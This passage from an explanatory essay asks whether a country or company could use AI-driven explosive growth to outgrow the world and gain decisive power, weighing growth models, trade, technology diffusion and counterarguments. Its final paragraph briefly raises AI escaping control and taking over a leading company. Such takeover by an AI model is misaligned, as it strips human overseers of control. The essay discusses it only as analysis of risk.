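This couldn't happen if every country kept growing at the same steady rate, because their relative sizes would never change. Davidson thought growth might instead get faster and faster once AI and robots could do all work. More output would pay for more robots, which would produce more output. He acknowledged that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much. He illustrated the idea with the equation

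$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where *Y* is a country's output, *Y*₀ is its output at the start and *k* is a constant. An economy's growth rate is then proportional to its size. Suppose the leader has 60% of the world's output and grows at 6% a year at first, while everyone else together has 40% and grows at 4%.

| Year | Leader's growth rate | Others' growth rate | Leader's share of world output |
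| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6% | 4% | 60% |
| 10 | 15% | 7% | 69% |
| 15 | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| 16 | 150% | 11% | 93% |

Most of the change comes at the end, when the leader is growing at rates no economy has ever reached. One country's output would have to double at least every couple of years for it to leave the others far behind. Davidson thought AI and robots might eventually allow output to double in weeks.

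Trade makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade with one another grow like a single large economy. The United States has about 25% of world output, so a bloc of all other countries would outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow such a bloc. Davidson thought AI might give the United States that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculated that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

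The leader also needs goods it can't make, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. Davidson considered a sudden end to trade that cut everyone's output to a third. A leader that had produced more than half of the total would still do so, and if its output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. The leader could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms. But these calculations assume that the leader can eventually make everything itself, and its suppliers would have considerable bargaining power until then.

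Davidson thought the spread of technology was the strongest objection. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting methods that others had worked hard to develop. A leader can try to keep its AI secret, but buyers can take apart its robots and chips. Its own companies would also want to sell abroad. An American AI company might earn the most by helping German factories make better robots, because Germany already has factories and workers. The robots would then be in Germany, where they could build more.

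To stop this, the American government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson concluded that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thought the most likely version was a group of allies extending today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized control of the American government might also try it.

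Allies might worry about being left behind later. If 51 of 100 equal members can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thought a shared ideology or binding commitments might prevent this, and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

He also considered space resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the solar system would easily dominate economically. But space resources might only help an already dominant country stay dominant. If a country with 60% of world output got 60% of the new resources, its share wouldn't change.

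Davidson thought a single company was less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still found the idea "strikingly plausible". Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was roughly $17 billion, or about 0.06% of world output at a yearly rate. That share would have to double nearly ten times to reach half of world output.

A company's chances of gaining decisive power would depend mainly on how fast factories could multiply. Suppose it controlled 5% of the world's industrial capacity and had a six-month lead, during which nobody else grew. Its share would rise to only 17% if its factories doubled every three months, but to 77% if they doubled every month. With 77%, it might no longer need to trade with anyone. No economy in 2026 is growing at close to either rate.

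### The case against a decisive advantage

All these arguments assume that a leader can get far enough ahead and stay there. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt this, even if one country develops human-level AI first.

AI may improve in small steps, none of which is decisive. A leader at capability level 30 might easily dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. With a seven-month lead, the leader would be 15 levels ahead only if it reached a new level every two weeks. The market in 2026 looks much closer to the case with a rival at level 29, since three companies' best models were nearly tied in July.

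Better AI may also be slow to change the balance of military power. The paper cites work by Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier technologies with many uses and doubted that countries could quickly turn a lead in AI into military dominance. Armies still need large numbers of weapons, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. Whoever leads in AI might need new kinds of weapons, or much better strategic decisions, to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent.

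Catching up is usually easier than advancing the frontier. Followers can distil the leader's models, and a well-resourced state could probably steal them. In 2025, experts generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 can withstand the most capable states. According to one paper, the companies would need more than a few months to reach level 4 or 5.

The evidence from 2026 supports the claim about catching up, at least for now. Chinese developers remain only about seven months behind with far less compute, probably in large part because of distillation. But they are copying models that American companies sell, which they couldn't do if a research monopolist kept its best models secret. Even if China stole the best American model and both countries used all their chips to run it, the United States could still run about seven times as many copies.

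Rivals don't have to catch up if they can stop the leader by sabotage or attack. *Against racing to AGI* argues that they would have strong reasons to try once they believed the leader was about to dominate them. The leader would therefore have to defend its data centres before it had the advantage meant to protect it. The paper acknowledges that better security might defeat such attacks and prevent theft, and that nobody knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

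A very fast takeoff could overcome many of these obstacles, because a lead of a few months would then be worth much more. But it would also leave less time to make the AI safe, and a leader can have a DSA only while it controls its own AI. METR thought Anthropic's July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, so the danger of losing control mainly concerns later systems. Kokotajlo thinks AI might take over a leading company before the company takes over a government, in which case the company's owners would gain no power from winning the race.
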